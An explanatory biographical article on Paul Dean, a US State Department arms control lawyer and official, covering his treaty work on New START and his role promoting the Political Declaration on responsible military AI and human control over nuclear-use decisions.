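# Paul Dean, US arms control official: his career and his work on military AI

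## Who is Paul Dean, and what did he do before he joined the arms control bureau?

Paul Dean is an American lawyer who worked at the US State Department from 2003 to 2025. He finished his government career in the department's arms control bureau, where he was Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary (PDAS), the second-ranking official, and twice the acting head. In that post he spoke for the United States on military uses of artificial intelligence and on the principle that humans should keep control over the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Since May 2025 he has been a vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit.

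Dean was a treaty lawyer for most of his career and came to AI late. The fullest published biography, *Paul Dean* from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, credits him with negotiations on arms control, nonproliferation, international criminal justice, commercial arbitration, human rights, counterterrorism, sanctions and the department's information controls. AI is not on that list, but NTI's *Paul Dean* now includes "AI & Emerging Tech" among his four fields of expertise.

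### Ranks and posts

The State Department divides much of its Washington staff into bureaus, each covering a region or a subject. The arms control bureau was one of three that reported to a single Under Secretary, and the other two handled nonproliferation and political-military affairs, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security*. The arms control bureau was called the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC) until 13 November 2023, when the department renamed it the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS).

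An Assistant Secretary heads a bureau and must be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Mallory Stewart, later Dean's superior, therefore had to go before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before she could take over AVC. Below the Assistant Secretary are Deputy Assistant Secretaries, who each handle part of the bureau's work. Frank Rose, who ran AVC from 2014 to 2017, had earlier been the deputy for space and defense policy, which covered missile defense, military space policy, chemical and biological weapons and conventional arms control, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Biography of Frank A. Rose* (2017). The PDAS is the senior deputy, who works across the whole bureau and stands in when the top post is empty. The job can be large. The neighboring nonproliferation bureau has nearly 300 staff in 14 offices, according to *Ann Ganzer*, a Nuclear Regulatory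 Commission profile of that bureau's PDAS.

Dean spent about his first 15 years at the State Department in the Office of the Legal Adviser, known as "L". The Legal Adviser counsels the Secretary of State, the bureaus and the embassies on all legal questions that arise in foreign policy, according to the department's manual, *1 FAM 240 Office of the Legal Adviser (L)* (2009). Attorney-advisers do the daily work, and Assistant Legal Advisers run L's offices, which are divided by subject.

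| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| Before 2003 | Clerk to a federal judge in Texas; lawyer at Covington & Burling, Washington |
| 2003 | Joins the State Department |
| 2009–10 | Legal adviser to the US delegation negotiating New START, Geneva; then lead executive branch lawyer for its ratification |
| 2011–14 | Head of the Treaty Office |
| After the Treaty Office, years unpublished | Head of L's Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control and of its Office of Management |
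| 2018–21 | Legal Counselor, US Embassy, The Hague |
| 13 March–18 April 2022 | Acting head of AVC |
| Start date unpublished; in post by November 2023 | PDAS in the arms control bureau |
| 20 January–5 May 2025 | Acting head of ADS |
| From May 2025 | Vice president, NTI |

Most of the entries before 2022 rest on Sandia's biography. Other organizations have published versions of it, in places word for word. All of these versions probably come from one official text, so their agreement adds little evidence.

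### Classics, law and the move to government

Dean studied Greek and Latin at Florida State University, where he graduated first in his class. He then studied law at the University of Texas, where he was an articles editor of the *Texas Law Review*. He clerked for a federal judge in Texas and practiced at Covington & Burling, a large Washington firm.

He started at the firm a few days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He later told the Service to America Medals, an annual prize program for federal employees, that he remembered talking with friends about foreign policy and thinking "we should be a part of that". He moved to the State Department in 2003. Few details are public about his work there until he was in Geneva six years later.

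### New START

New START was the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It set a ceiling of 1,550 strategic warheads (Leone 2022, *State Dept. official won't endorse unilateral U.S. commitment to New START*). It also restored the mutual inspections that had lapsed in 2009.

Nearly everything known about Dean's part in it comes from a prize citation by the Service to America Medals, which named him a finalist in 2011. The citation relies only on Dean and two of his superiors, so its praise is weak evidence, but it describes his tasks specifically enough to be useful.

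He spent six months in Geneva as one of two legal counsels to a large American team drawn from several agencies, though his biographies call him the delegation's legal adviser. When either side made a proposal, he advised on its legal consequences. He also drafted parts of the treaty. Harold Koh, then the Legal Adviser and head of Dean's office, described this division of labor as one in which the negotiators discuss concepts and someone else has to turn them into a binding document.

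He also had to make sure that the English and Russian versions had the same legal meaning. If a phrase covers more in one language than in the other, the two countries have in effect promised different things, and they may not find out until they are in a dispute. Dean's biographies list Spanish, French, German, Latin and Ancient Greek, but not Russian, so he presumably worked with linguists on this.

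The second stage was Senate approval. The president cannot ratify a treaty until two-thirds of the senators present consent to it, and the administration must first send them the text and supporting documents. Dean worked on that package and wrote a 200-page legal analysis. Through the summer of 2010 he helped answer nearly 1,000 written questions from senators. He also prepared the administration's witnesses for their hearings and negotiated with senators and their staff over last-minute problems.

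Much of the trouble was over missile defense. Some senators feared that the treaty would limit American missile defense, and Dean took Senate staff through the detailed provisions to reassure them. He recalled the process as "pretty confrontational" at times. The Senate could not rewrite the treaty without sending it back to Moscow, but senators can attach conditions and statements to their own resolution of consent. Those could be worded to meet a senator's worry without changing the agreement with Russia or giving away the president's powers. Koh praised Dean for his skill at finding such wording, often on the spot.

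The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. With 97 senators voting, it needed 65 votes to pass.

The Russian legislature still had to give its own approval, and officials in Moscow, who had followed the fight in Washington, wanted to know what the senators' additions meant. Dean answered their questions and held several direct talks with the Russian legal adviser, arguing that the essential obligations had not changed since the negotiations. Newell Highsmith, an assistant legal adviser who worked with him, said Dean had built a rapport with the Russians during the negotiations, which presumably helped.

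Dean continued to work on New START, and by 2023 he was the US commissioner to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that dealt with compliance and implementation under the treaty.

### The Treaty Office and *Bond v. United States*

From 2011 to 2014 Dean ran L's Treaty Office, whose head is formally called the Assistant Legal Adviser for Treaty Affairs. His successor, Michael Mattler, was the principal adviser to the State Department and other agencies on negotiating, concluding, carrying out and interpreting US international agreements, according to Just Security's *Michael Mattler*. The office also compiles *Treaties in Force*, the annual guide to the agreements that bind the country, a duty listed in a manual of the U.S. Department of State (1985).

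According to his official biography, Dean appeared before the Supreme Court in 2013 in *Bond v. United States*. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had learned that her husband was the father of her closest friend's unborn child. As Chief Justice John Roberts recounted in his opinion, she took an arsenic compound from her employer and bought a second toxic chemical on Amazon. Between November 2006 and June 2007, she went to the friend's home at least 24 times to spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend's only injury was a small burn on her thumb. The local police did nothing, but postal inspectors put up cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon.

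The weapons charge stemmed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997. The treaty bans the development, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires each member country to outlaw them at home. It is not self-executing, meaning that it binds the United States toward other countries but creates no crime in an American court until Congress passes a law. Congress passed one in 1998 that closely followed the treaty's definitions. Read literally, the law covered Bond's powders, because it defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, and counts it as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research.

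Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal. The US Constitution leaves ordinary local crime to the states, and her appeal raised the question of whether Congress could legislate on such crime because a treaty called for it. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court had said that if a treaty is valid, a statute that carries it out is valid too. The government's treaty lawyers had good reason to care about Bond's challenge, because it put that rule at risk. Bettauer (2014), a former deputy legal adviser at the State Department, wrote in *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority* that losing the rule would have thrown into question the country's ability to implement many current and future treaties.

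On 2 June 2014 all nine justices agreed to reverse the conviction, but for different reasons. Roberts and five others did not decide the constitutional question. They held that courts should not read a federal statute as taking over local crime unless Congress has clearly said so, and that nobody speaking ordinary English would call what Bond did the use of a chemical weapon. Roberts suggested that the government's reading might make it a federal offense to poison goldfish with vinegar. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought the statute plainly covered Bond but exceeded Congress's powers when applied to her. The Court did not overrule *Missouri v. Holland*. Bettauer worried that if enforcement in local cases depends on 50 states, the United States may become a less reliable treaty partner.

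Dean did not argue the case, and his name does not appear in three records of it. The court's docket, *Carol Anne Bond, Petitioner v. United States* (2012), lists Solicitor General Donald Verrilli as arguing for the government on 5 November 2013. An earlier filing, the *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, in which the government asked the court not to hear the appeal, bears the names of Verrilli, Monaco and Vander Jagt (2012). A law reporter's edition of the decision, *Bond v. U.S* (2014), lists six lawyers for the government, all from the Justice Department.

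"Appeared" therefore cannot mean that he argued before the justices, as most readers would assume. He may have helped prepare the government's position on the treaty, or sat with its lawyers during the argument. Either would fit his job at the time, but no public document shows what he did.

After the Treaty Office, he led L's Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control and its Office of Management. He received a Presidential Rank Award, an honor for senior career officials, in 2016 and the Burton Award for Public Service in the Government in 2017. The State Department also gave him several Superior Honor Awards. By the end of this period, he had worked on arms control for the department as a lawyer in negotiations and in the Senate, and had managed the lawyers who advised on it.

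### The Hague

In 2018 Dean became Legal Counselor at the US Embassy in The Hague, in the Netherlands. The city has an unusual concentration of international courts, and the United States keeps a lawyer there to deal with them. Allen Weiner, who did the same kind of work from 1998 to 2001, was the government's principal legal representative to several of these institutions, according to his résumé at Stanford Law School (2025). Georgetown Law lists the institutions covered by Emily Kimball, who took the post in the fall of 2021: the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries; the International Criminal Court; the Iran-US Claims Tribunal; and other criminal tribunals and private-law bodies.

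According to his biography, Dean represented the United States before "consent-based" tribunals, which can hear a case against a country only if that country has agreed, either for the particular dispute or in advance through a treaty. Iran had two cases pending against the United States at the International Court of Justice in those years, both under a 1955 treaty.

He also managed relations with the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States has never joined the court, and relations between them were near their worst during his years there. In March 2020 the court's appeals judges authorized an investigation in Afghanistan that could have included American personnel. President Trump responded in June with an order permitting sanctions on court officials, and in September his administration sanctioned the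 chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda. President Biden revoked the order in April 2021. Officials in Washington made these decisions, but the embassy's lawyer had to keep dealing with the court while they were in force. Dean has left no public account of how he did it.

### Into the arms control bureau

Kimball was in The Hague by the fall of 2021, and Dean became the temporary head of AVC on 13 March 2022. None of Dean's published biographies covers the months in between or gives the date he became PDAS. He held the rank by 22 November 2023, when the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation (USGIF), a nonprofit, last updated its *Paul Dean* (2023). He may well have already held it in March 2022, since a PDAS stands in for an absent Assistant Secretary, but that is a guess based on the department's usual practice.

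His first period in charge lasted just over five weeks, until Stewart took office on 18 April 2022. Some lists of the bureau's heads give his title for that period as Acting Assistant Secretary, others as Senior Bureau Official. An Acting Assistant Secretary can use all the powers of the office, but the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 restricts who may act in a post that needs Senate confirmation, and for how long. A Senior Bureau Official runs the bureau without formally occupying the vacant post, and so can do only what the law allows a superior to delegate.

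People do not always distinguish "Acting" from "Senior Bureau Official". Thomas DiNanno, who ran the same bureau from 2019 to 2021, also appears in some lists as "Acting", but *Thomas G. DiNanno*, a profile from the Estonian research center ICDS, lists him as Senior Bureau Official. It is unclear which title was legally correct for Dean in 2022.

Stewart left on 20 January 2025, the day the administration changed, and Dean took charge again, this time for 15 weeks. When NTI announced his appointment, it gave his title for this second period as Acting Assistant Secretary.

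## What was his job in the arms control bureau, and how did military AI become part of it?

The arms control bureau's official mission did not include AI in August 2022, a few months after Dean's first period in charge. The mission statement from that month, *Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance* (U.S. State Department, 2022), covers weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, conventional weapons, space, cyber capabilities and missile defense. The July 2024 version, *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability* (U.S. State Department, 2024), adds "emerging military technologies, including AI and quantum computing".

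The bureau was working on AI earlier than the two statements suggest. In December 2020, one of its offices already dealt with AI's implications for national security, along with space, missile defense cooperation, the polar regions and cyber stability, according to an archived U.S. State Department page, *Office of Emerging Security Challenges*. Over the next few years, AI became one of the subjects the department used to explain the whole bureau's purpose.

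### Dean's share of the work

The bureau also assessed other countries' compliance with the bans on chemical and biological weapons and oversaw how the United States carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention at home, according to *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The profile also describes a risk reduction center, staffed around the clock, that exchanged notifications with more than 55 foreign partners, as arms control agreements required, so that a misread signal would not start a conflict.

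As Stewart's deputy, Dean was senior to the heads of these offices, but he did not necessarily run any of them from day to day. The department does not appear to have published a list of his duties. The best evidence of them comes from other people's records of what he did, most of which date from 2024.

That spring he led a delegation to Singapore and Vietnam. He told reporters in May that he had gone to discuss military AI, the ban on chemical weapons and nuclear stability, according to the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). On 30 May he was in The Hague to meet the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty. The director-general raised AI's risks and opportunities for the treaty's work, the OPCW (2024) reported. On 8 August he was in Phnom Penh, where the agenda was regional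 nuclear proliferation, arms control, military AI and chemical weapons, according to Cambodia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *H.E. KE Sovann meets with H.E. Paul Dean* (2024).

These records suggest that Dean was a generalist who could speak for most of the bureau's work in one meeting, and that AI was one of his regular subjects. His superiors handled the most prominent occasions. Stewart led the American side in talks with China's arms control chief, Sun Xiaobo, on 6 November 2023, the first round in several years. Under Secretary Bonnie Jenkins launched the Political Declaration and testified on arms control before the Senate.

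### A commission that did not meet

The president designated Dean to his second post, US commissioner to New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission. The date is not public, but USGIF's November 2023 biography already lists the title.

At the commission, either country could raise a complaint about the other's compliance, and the two settled details that the treaty had left open. In the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012), for example, the delegations agreed in Geneva that each country would share telemetry, the data that a missile transmits in flight, from one long-range missile launch of the previous year.

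By November 2023 the commission was no longer meeting. Stewart told the Arms Control Association's Kimball and Giacomo (2024), in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, that the two countries had been making progress on each other's concerns before the pandemic, but that Russia then kept the commission from meeting to pressure Washington over its support for Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The State Department called the suspension unlawful and said Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections, withholding notifications and not meeting in the commission, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

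The United States responded with countermeasures that Jenkins (2024) called proportionate and reversible in her Senate testimony, *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence*. It also sent Moscow a diplomatic note in September 2023 with ideas for what might follow the treaty. Russia rejected them three months later, again citing Ukraine. Stewart said US intelligence still believed that Russia had stayed within the treaty's limits at the end of 2023, though Washington could be less sure without the treaty's verification procedures.

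A commissioner's remaining work was presumably to advise on Russia's violations and the American response, but the public record does not show how much of that Dean did. When asked about arms control with Russia in the May briefing, he publicly urged Moscow to resume implementing the treaty and said that progress needed "a willing partner". Dozens of governments, by contrast, were willing to meet on military AI.

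### From a Pentagon directive to The Hague

According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, diplomats mostly treated military AI as a question about autonomous weapons until 2023. These weapons can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon set its own rules for them in 2012, in Directive 3000.09, which it updated on 25 January 2023. The directive is meant to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less damaging. With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it.

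Three weeks later, on 16 February, Jenkins launched the Political Declaration for the State Department at a summit on military AI in The Hague and invited all states to join, as Reuters (2023) reported. AVC released the text, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. The Netherlands and South Korea organized the summit. The Future of Life Institute credits the Office of Emerging Security Challenges with coordinating it, but the office more likely coordinated the American part.

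Much of the Declaration's content came from earlier American and NATO rules. Under one measure, governments should take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias", which is close to a principle the Pentagon adopted in 2020. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) traces that borrowing clause by clause. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration. The commentary credits civilian and military staff at the Pentagon and the State Department, along with allies, but does not name Dean or anyone else at State, so any part he had in the drafting remains unknown.

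At first, no other government backed the Declaration. The summit closed with a separate, modest "call to action" that some 60 governments, including China, signed, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. In April, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still called the Declaration a unilateral statement in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023). In October, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an account for the American Society of International Law, reported that Washington had still not announced any endorsing states.

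### What changed by November

The version that other countries endorsed in November 2023 had ten measures, down from twelve points, and no longer included two passages about human control.

One clause that Washington removed asked governments to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS (2024) later urged Washington to seek agreement on the nuclear norms it had removed. No official reason for the removal is public. One plausible explanation is that few of the countries Washington hoped to recruit had nuclear weapons, and the clause mattered most for those that did. The United States pursued the same commitment separately among the P5, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

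The other missing passage called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*. Under the final text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, personnel should instead exercise "appropriate care" and have enough training to make "context-informed judgments". The definition of AI also became more cautious. Its examples of what such systems do included "taking action" in February, but this was changed to "generating recommendations" in November.

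The Declaration is not a treaty, and its ten measures all begin with "States should". Steene and Jenks write that it neither adds to nor changes a country's obligations under international law, although the existing laws of war apply to AI as they do to anything else an army uses. An endorsing state undertakes to carry out the measures, make its commitment public and release "appropriate information" about its progress, but there are no inspections. The transparency measure requires only that a country's own defense personnel be able to audit its systems, and according to the commentary it gives outsiders no such right. Dean had spent years on New START, a very different agreement that provided for inspections and notifications.

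It is also much broader than the debate on autonomous weapons. Steene and Jenks say that "military AI capabilities" include software for payroll, recruitment and intelligence analysis as well as weapons.

### 13 November 2023

At the start of November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London the Declaration's first endorsements, from about 30 countries. On 13 November the State Department renamed the bureau and launched the Declaration's implementation.

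According to the official announcement, quoted in Global Security Review's *The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance Has Been Renamed*, the bureau kept its work on arms control agreements, missile defense and crisis communications. It also took on key responsibilities for security problems "relating to artificial intelligence, biotechnology, and quantum computing", and for promoting norms of responsible behavior for AI, outer space and cyberspace. The new name left out "verification" and "compliance". Curtis McGiffin, the retired Air Force colonel who wrote the article, welcomed the emphasis on deterrence and noted that there was far less to verify now that several arms control treaties had lapsed or been suspended. Dean's second post was a good example of this decline in verification work.

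The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists the 45 countries that had joined the United States by then. More than two-thirds are European. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are the only ones in East or Southeast Asia. China, Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia still had not joined as the endorsing states prepared for their first meeting, according to The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for the Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the outlet that the effort was commendable but that the countries whose military AI was most worrying were not taking part.

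### The first plenary

That meeting took place near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries. By then 54 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to the law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported that 46 of them sent representatives, and that 14 countries that had not endorsed it sent observers.

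The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's experience. Matthew Kuan Johnson, a Pentagon official, took delegates through an online toolkit that the department had built to help its staff apply its AI principles. The endorsing states then divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups, which were to report to a second plenary the following year. The remaining measure is a general promise that armed forces will adopt the principles.

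| Working group | Led by | What it was to work on |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, rigorous testing, and safeguards such as the ability to switch a system off |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, documentation that defense staff can audit, and appropriate care by personnel |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, and unintended bias |

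Stewart gave the opening speech and Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, the closing one. Breaking Defense interviewed both and does not mention Dean.

### The case for a treaty

Many governments and campaigners thought voluntary measures were the wrong approach. Since 2016 a group of government experts had been discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms. A clear majority of states wanted binding rules, according to the American Society of International Law, but the group works by consensus and the United States was among the opponents. In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot be used lawfully. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine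 such a treaty.

Stewart replied to this criticism in her April 2024 interview. She said there could eventually be a binding agreement, but argued that there was no agreed definition of AI and that a treaty is unenforceable if its parties do not agree on its terms. Her example was a Russian and Chinese proposal to ban weapons in space, which in her view lacked an accepted definition of a space weapon. She added that AI changes so fast that a treaty could soon be out of date, and that binding rules are worth having only if there is a way to check that countries obey them.

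The last point is probably her strongest. Other countries can see the debris when a missile destroys a satellite, but it is much harder to tell from outside how much of a targeting decision was left to software. The argument about definitions is weaker because it applies mostly to a treaty on all military AI. The campaigners wanted one on autonomous weapons, which negotiators could try to define by what the weapons do, although the expert group has not agreed on a definition of those either. On the pace of change, Stewart herself mentioned that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members update its lists of chemicals, which shows that a binding treaty can be designed to adapt.

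She also insisted the two approaches were compatible. The United States had supported an Austrian resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN, and Austria, which favored a binding agreement, was leading one of the Declaration's working groups. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* that the voluntary text might lead to binding rules.

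The interviewers also asked about reports that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review. Stewart would not comment on the reports but said that states should take steps against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Israel had not endorsed the Declaration, and even if it had, the text would have given other governments no way to hold it accountable.

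### Taking the Declaration to Southeast Asia

Dean's travels in 2024 fit Washington's effort at this stage to make a largely European group more representative. He discussed military AI that year in Singapore, which had endorsed the Declaration by November 2023, and in Vietnam and Cambodia, which were not on the list of endorsers. In the May briefing, a reporter asked how the United States decided which Indo-Pacific countries to approach first. Dean named no criteria, but said that the group already had members from every UN region, at different stages of adopting military AI, and that he wanted wide participation from Asia.

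Another reporter asked whether Southeast Asian governments had requested American help in adopting the technology. Dean replied that the Declaration was about agreeing on rules of behavior, not building any particular technical capacity. Jenkins counted 55 endorsing states on 15 May, one more than at the plenary. The Cambodian account of Dean's August visit lists the subjects discussed but no commitment to join.

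## What did he say about military AI and human control of nuclear weapons?

Dean explained the US position on both subjects on 2 May 2024, in an online briefing for journalists in the Asia-Pacific region. Five of the six reporters who questioned him asked about AI. The transcript, published by the U.S. State Department, shows that he did not address some of the questions.

### The argument for general rules

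Dean expected AI to "revolutionize militaries", and he repeatedly stressed that much of the change would come off the battlefield, in areas such as logistics. When a reporter in Bangkok asked about maritime domain awareness (tracking ships and what they are doing at sea), he said AI would have profound effects there too.

He was optimistic about most of this. He said AI would "significantly help militaries deliver on their international humanitarian law obligations", meaning the laws of war, and would help them base decisions on better facts. He offered no example of either. The claim is plausible in principle, since a commander who knows more about who is inside a building is better placed to spare civilians. But the same technology can produce targets faster than people can check them. Reports about Israel's Lavender system had raised that worry a few weeks earlier.

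Dean thought the danger of military AI lay in irresponsible use, and that the remedy was a set of rules general enough to fit any application. He called the Political Declaration's measures "meta rules". Such rules do not go out of date with each new system, and countries at very different stages of adopting AI can accept them. But they also leave most of the hard decisions to whoever applies them. For example, two defense ministries can both promise rigorous testing and still disagree about how many errors to allow.

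His most concrete example was the rule that armed forces should develop and use each AI application for a specific purpose. "That sounds basic," he said, but he did not want countries to buy a system and then use it for something its designers had never intended, because he saw a risk of mistakes and misinterpretation. He did not describe a particular case, but a navy might, for instance, buy software to spot fishing boats in protected waters and later use it to pick out warships. Software that performs well at the first task could perform badly at the second, and the sailors reading its output might have no way to tell.

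Dean's answer to that last problem was to teach the people who use a system how it works and how to recognize and resist automation bias.

Dean did not discuss large language models. The rule about purpose is harder to apply to them because their developers build them to do many things. An officer who asks one to summarize intelligence and then to compare plans of attack has not obviously misused it.

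He also made the Declaration sound firmer than it is. He called its measures "rules of behavior", said they would "ensure there is no accountability gap", and never mentioned that they are not binding.

### The nuclear answer

Dean made his best-known remark in reply to a question about a different subject, cyber attacks. Colin Clark of Breaking Defense said that under US policy a human must always make the final decision in an AI "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. He asked whether the US would press for a separate approach to cyber attacks in its talks with China, since they can happen very fast and may do no physical damage.

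The premise of Clark's question overstated American policy, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. Dean did not correct this. He said he was unsure whether Clark meant nuclear weapons, then answered as though he did. Dean said that in cases of "nuclear employment", the official term for using a nuclear weapon, "that decision would only be made by a human being". He added that the United States had said so publicly with Britain and France, and would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. He thought it would be especially welcome among the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

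He said nothing about cyber attacks. He may have misread the question, but nuclear weapons were also a much easier subject for him, because Washington had made a firm public promise about them, whereas the Declaration no longer called for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The United States could also make the promise without Russian or Chinese agreement. When a Guardian reporter asked about the treaty banning nuclear weapons, Dean said there were "no shortcuts" to disarmament and that no country could achieve it unilaterally.

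### Where the commitment came from

The joint statement he mentioned is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in July 2022 for a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. In a list of nine measures to reduce nuclear risk, the three governments promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy and did not mention AI.

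The US Department of Defense made much the same promise for the United States alone in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. In a passage on preventing accidental and unauthorized launches, it committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Both versions are wider than what Dean said, since he spoke only of the decision itself. "Informing" a decision presumably includes detecting an attack, assessing it and advising the president, while "executing" it includes passing on the order and launching the weapon. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and the president believed it and ordered a strike, a human would have made the decision, as Dean promised. But the 2022 wording also requires human involvement in the warning. Since Dean referred to the statement with Britain and France, he was probably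 summarizing the commitment, not narrowing it.

The United States cut the nuclear clause from the Political Declaration, so Dean had to rely on the 2022 commitment. The clause had used almost the same words as the 2022 paper, as Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once led the Pentagon's AI center, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

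Press reports broadened his statement. Greg Torode (2024), in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*, wrote for Reuters that Washington had committed to humans having "total control" over nuclear weapons. Dean did not use that phrase, which could be taken to cover everything from early warning to a missile's guidance in flight. Torode also wrote of decisions on "deploying" nuclear weapons. In arms control, deploying a weapon means putting it in position or into service, while employing it means using it. The Japan Times carried the same wording. Fox News also wrote "deploying" but quoted Dean's own sentence about nuclear employment, so its readers could see what he had promised.

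### What China and Russia did with the request

Masakatsu Ota of the Japanese news agency Kyodo News had asked the first question of the briefing. He wanted to know whether US-Chinese discussions on military AI had made progress and whether there was any chance of limiting AI in nuclear command and control. Dean responded by talking about the Declaration. He noted that China had not joined and said that Washington was open to constructive contributions from any country, but he did not say whether the discussions had made progress.

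There may have been little to report. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had agreed only on 26 April to hold their governments' first talks on AI, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that the day before the talks, an American spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority. The White House's summary of the talks mentioned AI safety and Chinese "misuse" of the technology. The Chinese delegation reportedly complained about US restrictions on computer hardware exports.

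China's defense ministry did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Dean's request that China adopt a position the United States already held. In February, China had urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first. China already professed that policy, but the Pentagon had rejected it for the United States in the 2022 review as too risky.

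US officials had made similar requests before Dean. In 2023, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan proposed that all of the P5 keep a human in the loop and adopt other measures, such as notifying one another of missile launches. Alexandra Bell (2024), the arms control bureau's deputy for nuclear affairs, said in July in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* that the five had not reached consensus on these proposals. She called the 2022 promise a "clear red line" on AI and automation and said that Washington had encouraged Beijing and Moscow to match it.

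China acted first, in November 2024, when President Xi Jinping and President Biden met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was close to what Dean had asked of Beijing six months earlier, but it was a non-binding understanding between two leaders, not a declaration by the P5. No public evidence connects it to his briefing, and Sullivan's proposal shows that more senior officials had been pursuing the idea for some time.

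Russia was not a party to the Lima understanding, and American officials had few opportunities to press Moscow on the issue because arms control between the two countries had stalled. A formal commitment by the major nuclear-armed states was still only a proposal in September 2026, when Daryl Kimball (2026) called for one in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

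### Trump and Xi in 2026

Kimball hoped that President Trump and Xi would open talks on nuclear risks and AI at their Washington summit that month. At the summit, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but nothing on AI in nuclear command.

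The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne reported.

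On paper, this agreement goes further than the Lima understanding because it would also cover conventional war. But it requires less of the human. Dean had said that a person would make the decision, whereas an officer who approves a computer's recommendation after a few seconds is arguably "involved". Bessent did not say which actions counted as major, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

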